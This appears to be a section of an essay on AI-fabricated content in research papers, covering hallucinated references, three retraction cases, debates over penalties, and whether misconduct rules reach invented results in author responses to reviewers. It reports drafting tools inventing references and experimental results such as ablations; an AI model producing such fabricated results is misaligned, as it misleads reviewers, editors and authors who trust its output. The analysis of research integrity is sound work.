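A decline in fabricated references may not carry over to fabricated results either. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran under a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past." A headline is weak evidence, and this one is hard to reconcile with the rate from earlier in the year, although papers published in early 2026 reflect the tools their authors used months before. Better tools could largely solve the problem of invented references, because a drafting tool with a search engine can look up each reference and delete the ones that don't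 exist. But no search can find the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so even if tools have stopped inventing references, they could still invent ablations. Authors who have learned to trust a tool's references might also check its results less carefully.

### Retractions and other penalties

Journals have begun to retract papers over unchecked AI output. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe three cases.

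The most instructive case is a commentary on the aging brain that PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published in September 2025 and retracted in July 2026. The authors had the PubMed identifiers of the papers they wanted to cite, used Microsoft Copilot to convert them into formatted references, and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so references in the published list could not be found in public databases. PNAS also objected to an AI-generated figure. The journal's policy makes authors fully responsible for AI-generated content and requires them to verify its accuracy.

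These authors started with correct information, and the tool replaced it with false information. The same can happen to an author who gives a drafting tool a genuine results file, so someone still has to compare the draft with the file.

In the second case, a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, two months after publishing it, because a model had invented some of its references. The corresponding author, a professor, had not prepared the references, but the University of Hong Kong said he had given up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. It said the first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary process.

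In the third case, from May 2026, the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper by a high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references. The journal also reported evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, so the references may not have been the only reason for the retraction.

Editors and researchers disagree about how severe the penalty should be. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. They reason that authors take responsibility for the entire paper by putting their names on it, and that retractions would encourage others to check. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the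 citation bears on the study's results. Topaz similarly prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the main findings.

Publishers' policies also leave room for judgment. When a submission has questionable references, Taylor & Francis returns it to its authors, and usually rejects it if those references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the paper. PLOS does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct. Its head of publication ethics says that misconduct involves intent, and that an author's institution has to decide whether misconduct occurred.

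An invented result in an author response would be serious even under Resnik's more lenient test. A citation to a nonexistent paper can be incidental, but it is hard to say the same of a new ablation, because its only purpose in a response is to persuade a reviewer that an objection no longer holds.

### When failing to check becomes misconduct

The US federal rule on research misconduct covers reckless fabrication as well as deliberate fabrication. It defines fabrication as making up data or results, so it applies more clearly to invented results than to invented references.

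Topaz believes that many of the papers in his audit contain "honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output." Under the federal rule, an investigator might want to separate the honest mistakes from the failure to verify. An author who checks every item, as Topaz did with his own commentary, but misses a mistake has a strong claim to honest error. Submitting a tool's draft unread, knowing that the tool invents results, looks much more like indifference to a known risk.

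The developers' warnings don't enforce anything, but an author who has read one can't easily claim to have been unaware of the risk. The warnings may be more useful for assigning blame for an invented result than for preventing it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a paper has several authors. A journal can retract the whole paper, which affects everyone named on it, but a misconduct finding depends on what a particular person did and knew. If one author pastes in an AI-drafted response and the others never see it, it would be hard to call the others reckless, even though they would all benefit if the paper were accepted. Recording who confirmed each claim protects the team as well as the reviewers.

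### Whether the rules cover a response to reviewers

All the retractions above concern published articles. By contrast, at many venues only the reviewers and the area chair or editor read an author response, and it may never become part of the paper.

The federal definition of fabrication covers an invented result in a response to reviewers, but the office that oversees these cases handles only research funded by the Public Health Service. Much machine learning research falls outside that group.

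The NeurIPS rule that authors are responsible for everything in a submission clearly covers the paper. It could reasonably extend to the responses authors post to reviewers a few weeks later, but naming responses in the rule would remove any doubt. At ICLR, authors can put new results directly into the revised paper, where any rule about papers would apply. The same invented ablation could therefore be easier to punish at one conference than at another, depending on where the author put it.

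Retraction is also an awkward remedy. If a model invents an ablation and the authors never add it to the paper, the published text may be entirely accurate, even though a reviewer may have raised a score because of the invented result. This is harder to correct than a reference list, because the journal can't easily work out what the reviewer would have decided without that result.

The difficulty of proving fabrication is a bigger obstacle than the wording of the rules. To show that an experiment never happened, someone has to ask the authors for code, logs or raw output, which they may have deleted for innocent reasons. Conferences could make this easier by requiring authors to keep records for any new result they report in a response. Organizers could then ask a random sample of authors for the log that supports one number. Honest authors could answer in minutes, and the chance of being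 asked would give others a reason to check their drafts before sending them.
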